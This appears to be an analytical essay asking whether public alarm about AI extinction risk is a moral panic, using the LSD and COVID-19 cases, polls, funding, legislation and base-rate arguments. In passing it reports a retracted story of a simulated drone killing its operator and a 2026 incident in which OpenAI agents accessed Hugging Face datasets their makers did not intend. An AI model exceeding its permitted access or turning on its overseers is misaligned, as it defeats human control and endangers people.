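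Refuting the claim that LSD damages chromosomes does not address everything people feared about the drug. Goode himself writes that LSD seemed to threaten the middle-class work ethic and view of the world. A father who thought his daughter would drop out of college and join the hippies would not have been much comforted to learn that her chromosomes were safe. Goode answers that few users ever adopted the hippie outlook, but that is another claim about the threat and needs its own evidence.

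### Whether the critics contradict themselves

The sociologists Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders used the same case in 2002 to argue against the whole idea of moral panic. Goode quotes them as saying that disproportionality is "so laden with ontological and methodological difficulties" that it is virtually useless as a guide. That is, they doubted both that there is anything definite to measure and that researchers could measure it.

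They also objected to the word "panic". According to Sproul, they pointed out that people caught in fires and floods usually cooperate, and that the United States banned LSD slowly, after much deliberation. Goode replies that Stanley Cohen meant only a loose analogy between moral panics and disasters, and that nobody expected Americans to react to a drug as if they were trapped in a burning building. Goode's argument is stronger, because a government can deliberate for years and still adopt measures out of proportion to the threat.

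Goode's main reply to his critics is that they contradict themselves, a charge he also makes against Waddington. According to Goode, the critics say that nobody can compare concern with threat, but also that concern about LSD was a rational response to a real danger.

It is less clear that Cornwell and Linders made both. Sproul reads their article as accepting that the reaction to LSD was disproportionate and denying only that such a slow, cooperative process should be called a panic. If Sproul is right, Goode spent much of his reply proving something his opponents had already granted. Cornwell and Linders would then have a similar problem, since people who think disproportion can't be measured should not be sure they have found some. They would not have this problem if their sentence about "difficulties" was aimed at the concept of moral panic as a whole, as Critcher reports it.

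Even if a critic does claim both that the concern is rational and that nobody can compare concern with threat, pointing out the contradiction doesn't show that disproportion can be measured. It shows that at least one of the claims is false, but not which. The critic could drop the first claim and keep the second, and Goode's verdict on LSD would then be as doubtful as the critic's. To answer the charge that disproportion is unmeasurable, Goode has to measure it in some case, with evidence like Sidney Cohen's review and a standard of proportion.

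The rejoinder is still useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who says that the risk of extinction from AI is impossible to estimate, even roughly, cannot also claim that people worry about it too much or too little.

### One false story about AI and one true one

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a London conference about a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. He said the drone's task was to destroy missile sites, and that it killed its human operator because the operator sometimes ordered it not to. News organisations around the world repeated the story. The Air Force then denied having run any such simulation, and the colonel said he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment".

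This is a clear example of Goode's first clue. Anyone the story had made more worried about AI should have returned to their earlier level of worry, but not below it, because a colonel's mistake at a conference does not make AI any safer. The colonel maintained that the outcome was plausible even though nobody had tested it, but that is an opinion and needs its own argument.

The story that OpenAI's agents accessed datasets held by Hugging Face in July 2026 is similar but true. Luccioni and LaCroix, who think fear of extinction is exaggerated, object to calling the agents "rogue". But they accept that the incident happened, since they describe it as a security failure.

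The two stories sound alike because in both an AI system does something its makers did not want. A sceptic who dismissed every story that resembled a film plot would have been right about the drone and wrong about OpenAI's agents. To tell the stories apart, someone had to check whether the events had happened, which requires no opinion about how dangerous AI is.

People can also exaggerate a true story. Describing the agents as having "escaped" in a headline would suggest that they planned to break free, but access to some datasets does not show such a plan. One incident also isn't enough to calculate a rate without knowing how many times such agents had worked without trouble, and by itself it provides little evidence about the chance of extinction.

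### The other clues applied to AI

Checking whether an unusual outcome is presented as typical works well for some present-day harms. If a newspaper describes one teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to harm herself and implies that every young user is in similar danger, researchers can examine a large sample of conversations to see how often this happens. Extinction is different because it could happen only once, and people who fear it do not claim that it is typical. Some of them think it is unlikely and, like engineers worried about a dam failing, already include that in their estimate of the risk.

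Vocabulary is the easiest clue to check, but it is a poor guide. The word "epidemic" is an exaggeration when a journalist uses it for road rage but not when a doctor uses it for cholera. "Extinction" is an exaggeration only if there is no serious chance of it, so a researcher cannot classify the word without estimating the threat. People who think concern about AI is excessive use heated language too. Andreessen wrote of "hysterical fear" and Trump of a "hoax", so if strong words were a sign that a position is unfounded, they would count against both sides. Strong words can also express enthusiasm. Sproul notes that American newspapers and magazines promoted psychedelics as potential wonder drugs in the 1950s, before turning against them.

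People vary a great deal in whether they have tried to check their claims. In their review, Bareis and colleagues found bold, unsupported assertions in academic papers on existential risk, so this sign of exaggeration applies to part of that literature. It does not apply to researchers who test AI systems and publish the results.

A licence for AI developers restricts a business, much as a licence restricts a drug company, and need not suspend anyone's constitutional rights. Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb a rogue data centre is far more drastic, but judging it requires an estimate of the danger. The LSD case also suggests caution about inferring panic from a severe law. Sproul argues that American officials were already considering a ban before the moral panic began, and would probably have imposed one without it.

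Activists have joined in, as the protest posters about killer robots and water use show. But people with many different interests would also join in if the danger were real, because it would affect them.

### Early COVID-19

To find out whether the clues separate false alarms from justified ones, one has to try them on a justified one. When the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, it had counted 4,291 deaths. It later estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, and that was with strong countermeasures in place. Yet anyone who went through Goode's list in the early months of 2020 could have found something to put beside every item:

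| Clue | What an observer could have found |
|---|---|
| False atrocity stories | People shared a map of sulphur dioxide over Wuhan as proof of mass cremations, but it showed a computer forecast and not measurements |
| Boiling rhetoric | The French president told the nation that it was at war |
| Unusual outcomes as typical | Newspapers gave prominence to the deaths of healthy young adults, although most of the dead were old |
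| Failure to check | Governments closed schools and businesses without knowing how many people had the virus |
| Hyperbolic words | Officials and reporters constantly called the situation "unprecedented" |
| Suspended guarantees | Many governments banned public gatherings, and Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no fixed end date |
| Activists joining in | Opponents of immigration called for closed borders, and supporters of a universal basic income called for regular payments to everyone |

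Six of the seven entries are hard to dispute. The entry on failure to check is debatable, because tests were scarce and many officials were trying hard to find out.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's indicator about greater harms would have failed too. On 9 March 2020 Trump pointed out on Twitter that 37,000 Americans had died of flu the year before, whereas the new virus had killed 22. By that comparison, flu deserved more concern than the virus, but about 350,000 Americans died of COVID-19 before the end of the year. Trump was comparing harm that had already occurred, while the fear was about expected harm. The two can differ enormously when something is spreading, because a number that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month.

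Goode wrote about *moral* panics, and he says that drug scares have a moral dimension that stories about mad cow disease and bird flu lack. A defender of the clues might object to applying them to COVID-19, which was a health emergency. But the clues are supposed to reveal disproportion, and a false story or an emergency law is no better evidence of disproportion when the subject is drugs than when it is a disease.

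*Moral panic about “covidiots” in Canadian newspaper coverage of COVID-19* applies moral panic theory to press treatment of people accused of ignoring pandemic rules. Newspapers may well have treated some of those people unfairly, but the virus was still dangerous. *Fake news on Facebook and their impact on supply chain disruption* also uses the theory to discuss the pandemic, and describes a moral panic as a mass movement "based on false or exaggerated news". False news was common in 2020, but accurate news also frightened people.

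One case cannot show how often these signs mislead. Researchers would have to score many alarms at their height, before the outcomes were known, and then compare the scores with the outcomes. There is some reason to expect the signs to mislead often, because more coverage brings more false stories. Suppose that 2 per cent of all news stories are false, whatever their subject. A minor scare that produces 500 stories will include 10 false ones, while a major danger that produces 50,000 will include 1,000. Someone who judged by the number of false stories would be most suspicious of whatever received the most coverage. Emergency laws could mislead in the same way, since governments have more reason to pass them when the danger is large.

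A reader learns more by removing the claims that fail a check and looking at what is left. In March 2020, a reader who threw out the sulphur dioxide map still had the reports of overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. A reader in 1971 who threw out the chromosome study and the story of the blinded men had much less reason to fear LSD, mainly because Sidney Cohen's review remained. Without the drone story, the case for worrying about AI still includes the Hugging Face incident and the arguments about losing control of more capable systems. The colonel's correction doesn't affect how strong those arguments are.

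## How large the reaction to AI is, in words, money and law

Researchers can measure the reaction to AI without knowing how dangerous AI is, because polls, grants, laws and company decisions are all on record. But the reaction looks large by some of these measures and small by others, so anyone who calls it excessive has to say which part they mean.

### What people tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points. The news story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay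 and Sanders, 2026) gives the answers as "too fast", "about right" (27 per cent) and "too slow" (8 per cent). About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Other polls in 2026 had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow. In a YouGov (2026) poll in early May, 71 per cent said it was advancing too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters said the same about the use of AI rather than its development.

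Small differences in wording make it hard to tell whether worry is growing. The headline figures barely changed between February and September, from 63 per cent in Pew's poll to 64 per cent in AP-NORC's. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll account for nearly everyone. If the unsure are left out of Pew's results, 75 per cent of the rest said "too quickly", and worry seems to have fallen by about ten points. Perhaps some people who would have told Pew they were unsure told AP-NORC that the pace was about right.

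These polls also count how many people are worried without measuring how worried they are or why. Someone who would like AI to develop a little more slowly gives the same answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, so many respondents were probably thinking about work. The 64 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of panic about extinction.

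People's use of AI suggests less worry than their survey answers do. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November, and the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 per cent. But people can use AI and still sincerely worry about it, just as a driver can support a speed limit, and giving up a chatbot would do nothing to prevent the disasters that some people fear.

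### What people read and search for

In 2023, newspapers heavily covered warnings about extinction from prominent researchers and executives, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

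Trippenbach and colleagues want more public pressure for AI regulation and were disappointed by the results of a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Concern is still widespread, though. In various polls, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

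These findings predate the events of 2026, and attention to extinction has probably grown since. Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October that the risk of AI escaping human control was emerging as a more pressing concern, but the photograph with their story shows what its caption calls "a small group" of demonstrators outside New York's City Hall.

### Money for safety and money for AI

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders of AI safety, with a best guess of what each gives. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $570 million, and its forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The largest forecast, $1 billion from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also covers catastrophic risks other than AI.

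On these figures, giving more than tripled in a year. Stanford University's annual AI Index put American investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to The Decoder (2026), which is about $500 for every dollar that the listed funders gave to safety in 2025. A critic could cite the tripling as a sign of panic, and a worried person could cite the ratio as a sign of neglect. Both would have their figures right, but neither figure shows how much spending the danger would justify.

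Charitable giving also reflects the views of very few people. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, accounts for more than 70 per cent of the 2025 total. An earlier *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from July, noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that the growing prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Giving can therefore rise sharply without any change in public opinion.

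The bulletin leaves out most of what AI companies spend on safety. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is far larger than one dollar in 500, but it is a share of one company's research computing rather than of money.

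Election spending on AI is hard to classify because only the pro-safety money is a reaction to the danger of AI. The political fund Leading the Future, which aimed to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz (Marc Andreessen's investment firm) and others. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that funds favouring AI safety had become a major force. Curi (2026) described the same trend in *AI safety money floods into political races*. The money opposing regulation is a reaction to other people's concern, so a total that included both would make the country look more frightened than it is.

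### Laws and bills

The harshest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

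The laws that legislators have actually passed are much milder:

- The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.
- The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.
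- A California law of 2025 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

None of these laws bans the development of more capable systems. Officials have also used laws that were not written for AI. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harm to minors, modelling their case on an earlier consumer-protection suit against Meta.

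Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a drastic one mainly shows how its sponsors feel. The Sanders bill may well be excessive, and a critic can say so without waiting for it to pass, but an excessive proposal would not show that the country's laws on AI are excessive.

### A six-week delay

Companies have reacted too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give it time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Its smaller-scale research continued.

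Six weeks is a long training delay for a company in a race. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders thought the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. But the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate comes from a model and can't be checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay. A small effect is plausible, though, since other companies did not have to stop and Anthropic's smaller experiments continued.

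So the delay counts as six weeks if we measure what Anthropic gave up, but as two or three days if we measure the time the world gained. People who think Anthropic overreacted are probably thinking of what it gave up, while those who call the delay a token gesture are thinking of its effect on the danger, so they could disagree even if they accept both numbers.

### Alarm about one danger and calm about another

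Perhaps a critic can avoid some of these difficulties with a relative test, which compares two reactions. The critic asks why danger A alarms people when danger B, which is at least as harmful, does not.

Cohen raises the uncomfortable question of why sociologists dismiss the reaction to one thing as "another moral panic" while ignoring something that may matter more. He replies that such questions are "not just legitimate questions but *the* questions", because he wants to study the poor fit between events and reactions. This includes both people blowing a trivial offence out of all proportion and people denying or ignoring massacres.

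Goode cites Cohen but asks the question about the public. Americans in the 1960s feared that people on LSD would lose their minds or jump off buildings thinking they could fly. Goode points out that alcohol can also cause hallucinations, delusions and a false sense of invincibility, but drinking caused no comparable outrage. In the 1980s, he adds, the news was full of "crack babies", whose supposed syndrome turned out to be false, while alcohol was undoubtedly harming unborn children.

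The attraction of this test is that it needs only a ranking of the threats, not their absolute size. Write R(A) and R(B) for the two reactions and T(A) and T(B) for the two threats, and suppose that

R(A) > R(B), although T(A) ≤ T(B).

If a proportionate reaction depends only on the size of the threat, and is never weaker for a larger threat, then the reaction to A should be no stronger than the reaction to B, because A is no worse. The reaction to A was stronger, so at least one of the two reactions was out of proportion.

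Even for LSD and alcohol, the ranking depends on how one measures harm. Alcohol did far more harm in total because tens of millions of Americans drank. But a parent advising a teenager would care more about the danger to each user, and until scientists refuted the chromosome study, it wasn't obvious that alcohol was worse by that measure. LSD was also new and could have spread, so its expected harm might have been larger than its harm so far.

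A sensible standard may also depend on more than the size of the threat. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and gave up the ban in 1933. A drug that few people had tried might have been easier to stop, so a stricter policy on LSD could make sense even if alcohol did more damage. This would not excuse the false stories about men going blind, but it does make unequal laws weaker evidence of a mistake than unequal beliefs about harm.

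Cohen also suggests comparing countries to find out why the same condition causes a panic in one and not in another. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, while Southeast Asian countries remained among the most optimistic. Human extinction caused by AI would kill Indians and Malaysians alike, so a difference in how much they fear it could not reflect a difference in the danger. But nervousness about AI also includes worry about jobs, and the danger to jobs does vary by country.

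### Ranking extinction against present harms

The complaint that people should worry about AI's present harms instead of extinction relies on a relative test. Its first premise is that people react more strongly to the risk of extinction.

On the available evidence, that premise is false for the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to move them to action. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The premise looks better for large donors, and the complaint may be fair to a few of them. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that included AI's effects on democracy, workers and people's rights, much less than the funders in Manifund's bulletin give to AI safety.

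The other premise is that present harms are at least as bad as the threat of extinction. This ranking depends on the probability of extinction, which can only be counted as an expected harm. Suppose that the present harms of AI are as bad as 10,000 deaths a year. With eight billion people alive, extinction is the larger threat if its probability is above one in 800,000 a year. If the present harms are as bad as a million deaths a year, the threshold is one in 8,000.

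To rank the threats this way, people need to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. That makes the relative test easier than an absolute one, but people who disagree about AI may still put the probability on opposite sides of the threshold. Experts can differ by a factor of a thousand even about a machine they have built. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that NASA managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned put it at about one in 100. A disagreement that large would be enough to reverse the ranking in the example with a million deaths.

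The calculation also converts every present harm into a number of deaths. Some people would say that being refused a job by biased software is an injustice that can't be measured in deaths. Others would count the loss of all future generations as part of extinction, which would greatly lower the threshold.

The editors of *Nature* ranked present dangers above future ones when they urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* asks why people should not care about both, since regulators will have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later choices. Nobody needs to rank the dangers when one measure addresses both, as a duty to report accidents might, but a ranking is still necessary when they compete for the same money or staff.

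People who think the world worries too little about AI can use the same test. If extinction from AI is a worse threat than unemployment, the public is wrong to rank AI below unemployment. This argument is no stronger than the critic's, because it also depends on a disputed ranking.

Campaigners who worry about extinction can complicate these comparisons by drawing attention to other harms. Trippenbach and colleagues regard extinction as a real risk but advise campaigners to talk about harms closer to home. They recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be", and acknowledge that one teenager's death can lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. If campaigners follow this advice, the public could overestimate a present harm because of other people's concern about extinction.

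### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Critics often add that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly divided participants into groups. One read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style the same across groups.

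Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating compared with the control group. The P value in brackets is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance, adjusted for the large number of comparisons. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

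| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

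The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Only one of the six results for immediate harms was negative, and concern about these harms clearly rose in the first experiment. In the third experiment, participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

After reading about extinction, people in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a fall that only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment had more participants and found no such fall. A calculation from its unadjusted P value of 0.45 suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, though their data cannot exclude a small effect.

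The experiments also have limits that larger samples would not remove. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public has been hearing about extinction for years. Participants could also rate every danger a ten, while newspapers and parliaments have to choose among dangers because their space and time are limited.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, calls the question of distraction contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

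Government actions in 2023, when warnings about extinction first became prominent, fit both views. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Two days later Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where three of the four discussions about risks focused mainly on catastrophic ones. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on present harms. If that was their reason, the programme reflects a division of labour and does not show that fear of extinction had pushed other problems aside.

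## Whether past false alarms show that this one is false

People once feared that radio would ruin children's health and that overpopulation would starve the world within a decade. If most alarms about new technology proved exaggerated, the alarm about AI is probably exaggerated too. This argument isn't circular, because what happened to radio listeners in the 1940s does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

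Insurers reason the same way. A company that has never seen a particular nineteen-year-old drive sets his premium by how often other nineteen-year-olds have crashed. Those drivers are its reference class, the past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. The share who crashed is the base rate.

### The case for expecting a false alarm

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, points out that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

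Orben describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it. Researchers have asked about addiction to radio, comic books, television, video games and social media in turn.

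Psychologists have also suggested why false alarms recur. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Socrates complained that writing would make learners forgetful, but hardly anyone says so now. If unfamiliarity is enough to cause alarm, each generation will raise some alarms about harmless things.

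An article in Reason applied the argument to social media, saying that earlier panics had "failed the test of time" and that readers should therefore be warier of the current one. In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, Bracanović (2026) makes a more cautious version of the argument about AI. He cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which devices such as early portable cameras alarmed people and then became normal, and suggests that some present concerns about AI may fade too. He accepts that many of these concerns are legitimate.

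Ben Landau-Taylor extends the argument to extinction in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). Since the First World War, he writes, the public has expected modern weapons, nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming to destroy civilisation, and none has. He thinks writers went each time from saying a catastrophe was possible to saying it was coming soon, and people then lost interest after twenty or thirty years. He also says readers should judge each prediction on its technical merits, so he treats the record as a reason for suspicion rather than as proof.

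Together these claims make a respectable argument. People seem to raise alarms far more often than disasters follow, and they have motives that have little to do with the danger. Someone who knows nothing else about AI should use the share of past alarms that were warranted as a first estimate of the chance that this one is, and should revise that estimate only on good evidence about AI itself.

Orben's history supports this argument less than it first appears to. She defines a technology panic as a time of intense public worry about a technology, whether or not the worry is excessive. She also says that evidence did not calm the public in any of her cases, and that people moved on to the next technology. A parent may stop worrying about television because the children have stopped watching it. People also got used to strangers with cameras, but they may still have lost privacy. Orben also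 calls it "problematic" to predict the effects of new technologies from the past, because new and old technologies are often too different.

### How alarms get onto the list

The premise that most alarms were false usually rests on a list of famous panics, and alarms get onto such a list because somebody judged them excessive. The list leaves out warnings that proved right. For example, people remember asbestos as a scandal in which the warnings should have been heeded.

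Suppose there have been 100 loud alarms about new technology, of which 60 were excessive and 40 were warranted. A historian writes a book of panics that includes 80 per cent of the excessive alarms and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the warranted ones. The book then has 50 entries, of which 48, or 96 per cent, were excessive. A reader who treated the book as a fair sample of alarms would give the next one a 4 per cent chance of being warranted, when the right figure is 40 per cent.

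In general, if f is the share of all alarms that were excessive, the share in the book is

0.8f ÷ [0.8f + 0.05(1 − f)].

The table applies this to three imaginary histories of 100 alarms each.

| Excessive alarms among all 100 | Entries in the book | Excessive alarms in the book | Share of the book that was excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 | 64 | 98% |
| 60 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 80% |

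In the bottom row, people were right to be alarmed four times out of five, yet four-fifths of the book still consists of excessive alarms. The book is shorter in that case, but readers could learn from its length only if they knew how many alarms there had been altogether.

An alarm can also count as a moral panic when the threat is enormous. Garland cites Simon Watney's analysis of the reaction to AIDS in the early 1980s as a study of how society finds scapegoats. The hostility towards gay men was excessive, but the disease has since killed more than 40 million people. Calling the reaction a moral panic doesn't imply that people were wrong to fear the virus.

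Every past alarm about human extinction must have been false or premature, however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to record a true one. Smaller catastrophes do leave survivors, so the fact that no industrial accident has killed a tenth of humanity is at least some evidence that such accidents are rare.

### Attempts at a fairer count

An unbiased list of past alarms would need a selection rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. For example, a researcher could list every technology that one newspaper described as dangerous on its front page between 1950 and 1980, and only then find out what happened. The list would have to include warnings that came true. Whoever judged the outcomes would need the option of "undecided" and would have to consider what would have happened if nobody had responded.

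No one seems to have done all of this for technology in general. The best-known count began with a collection published by the European Environment Agency in 2001 of cases where authorities had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the editors received no suitable ones.

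Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched for cases that somebody had called false alarms, and found 88. They confirmed only four:

- the American response to swine flu in 1976;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on food irradiation;
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

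About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In roughly another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on published lists of false alarms. If a third of the entries were real dangers, the compilers did not check very carefully. But Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false positives are "few and far between". They started with cases that other people had labelled false, not with a sample of all alarms, so they could not calculate how often alarms are false.

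Their definition also excludes many ordinary false alarms, because it counts a case only if a government regulated the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false and did great harm, but they put it among the "unregulated alarms", so it isn't one of the four. Cox (2007) also complained in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real.

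One of their main sources, a 2004 book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, has a better design. It covers true warnings as well as false alarms, and its cases date from 1948 to 1971, long enough ago that many of the outcomes are known.

In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, used past alarms to make a prediction about the alarm over global warming. They searched the literature and asked experts for similar situations, and obtained 71 suggestions. They kept the 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of human catastrophe and people had called for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate, and concluded that the warming alarm was false as well.

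The statistician Andrew Gelman knew two of the 26 cases well. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he noted that Green and Armstrong had coded the forecast about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, as wrong about the direction of the effect. That would mean radon protects people from cancer, whereas most experts think it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. He also objected to comparing such limited risks with a warming planet. The planet has kept warming since then, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial average. So the argument from past alarms has failed at least once when someone used it to dismiss a large threat.

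### Coffee and halibut

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about a version of the argument he kept seeing online, that because people once wrongly thought coffee was dangerous, AI will be safe too. He compared this to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish. One false alarm shows only that alarms can be false, which people already knew.

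Alexander then looked for a better argument behind the coffee story. Perhaps it is meant to remind people of a general rule that alarms tend to be false. But he could list cases where people had worried too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone relying on the rule would first have to show that needless panics outnumber failures to worry, and he doubted that anyone had done so or perhaps ever could.

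He also pointed out the same mistake on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about the dangers of AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a reason not to be certain that superintelligence is impossible, but it is no more a reason to expect superintelligence than the false alarm about coffee is a reason to rule out a disaster.

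In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Collins and Collins reply by comparing accurate past predictions of doom with inaccurate ones. That is the right comparison, provided they did not pick the cases to suit the conclusion. They also discuss actionable solutions as a feature of legitimate concerns. Whether a problem has such solutions may help people decide what to work on, but it is a poor test of danger, since an incurable disease can still kill.

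Another reply is that the coffee story is shorthand for dozens of similar stories that the listener is supposed to remember, and nobody means it as a complete proof. This is a fair reading, but people remember the stories that are funny afterwards, so their memories have the same fault as the historian's book. The coffee story may not even be a good example. Alexander points out that some people did plot revolution in coffee houses, as kings had feared.

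A better reply is that if every generation says its children are getting worse, whatever the children are like, then hearing the same complaint again is no evidence about today's children. The same may be true of some complaints about chatbots. But this is only a reason to disregard those complaints as evidence, and it doesn't affect any other evidence about chatbots.

### Which past alarms resemble this one

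Even someone who compiled a fair list would have to decide which entries to compare with AI. Orben's cases mostly concern children's leisure, so they are a reasonable reference class for the worry that teenagers spend too long talking to chatbots, but they have little to do with the worry that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves.

The six earlier fears in Landau-Taylor's essay are closer to that worry, but six is a small number. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how little it can show. If s out of n past cases came true and nothing else is known, the probability for the next one is

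(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

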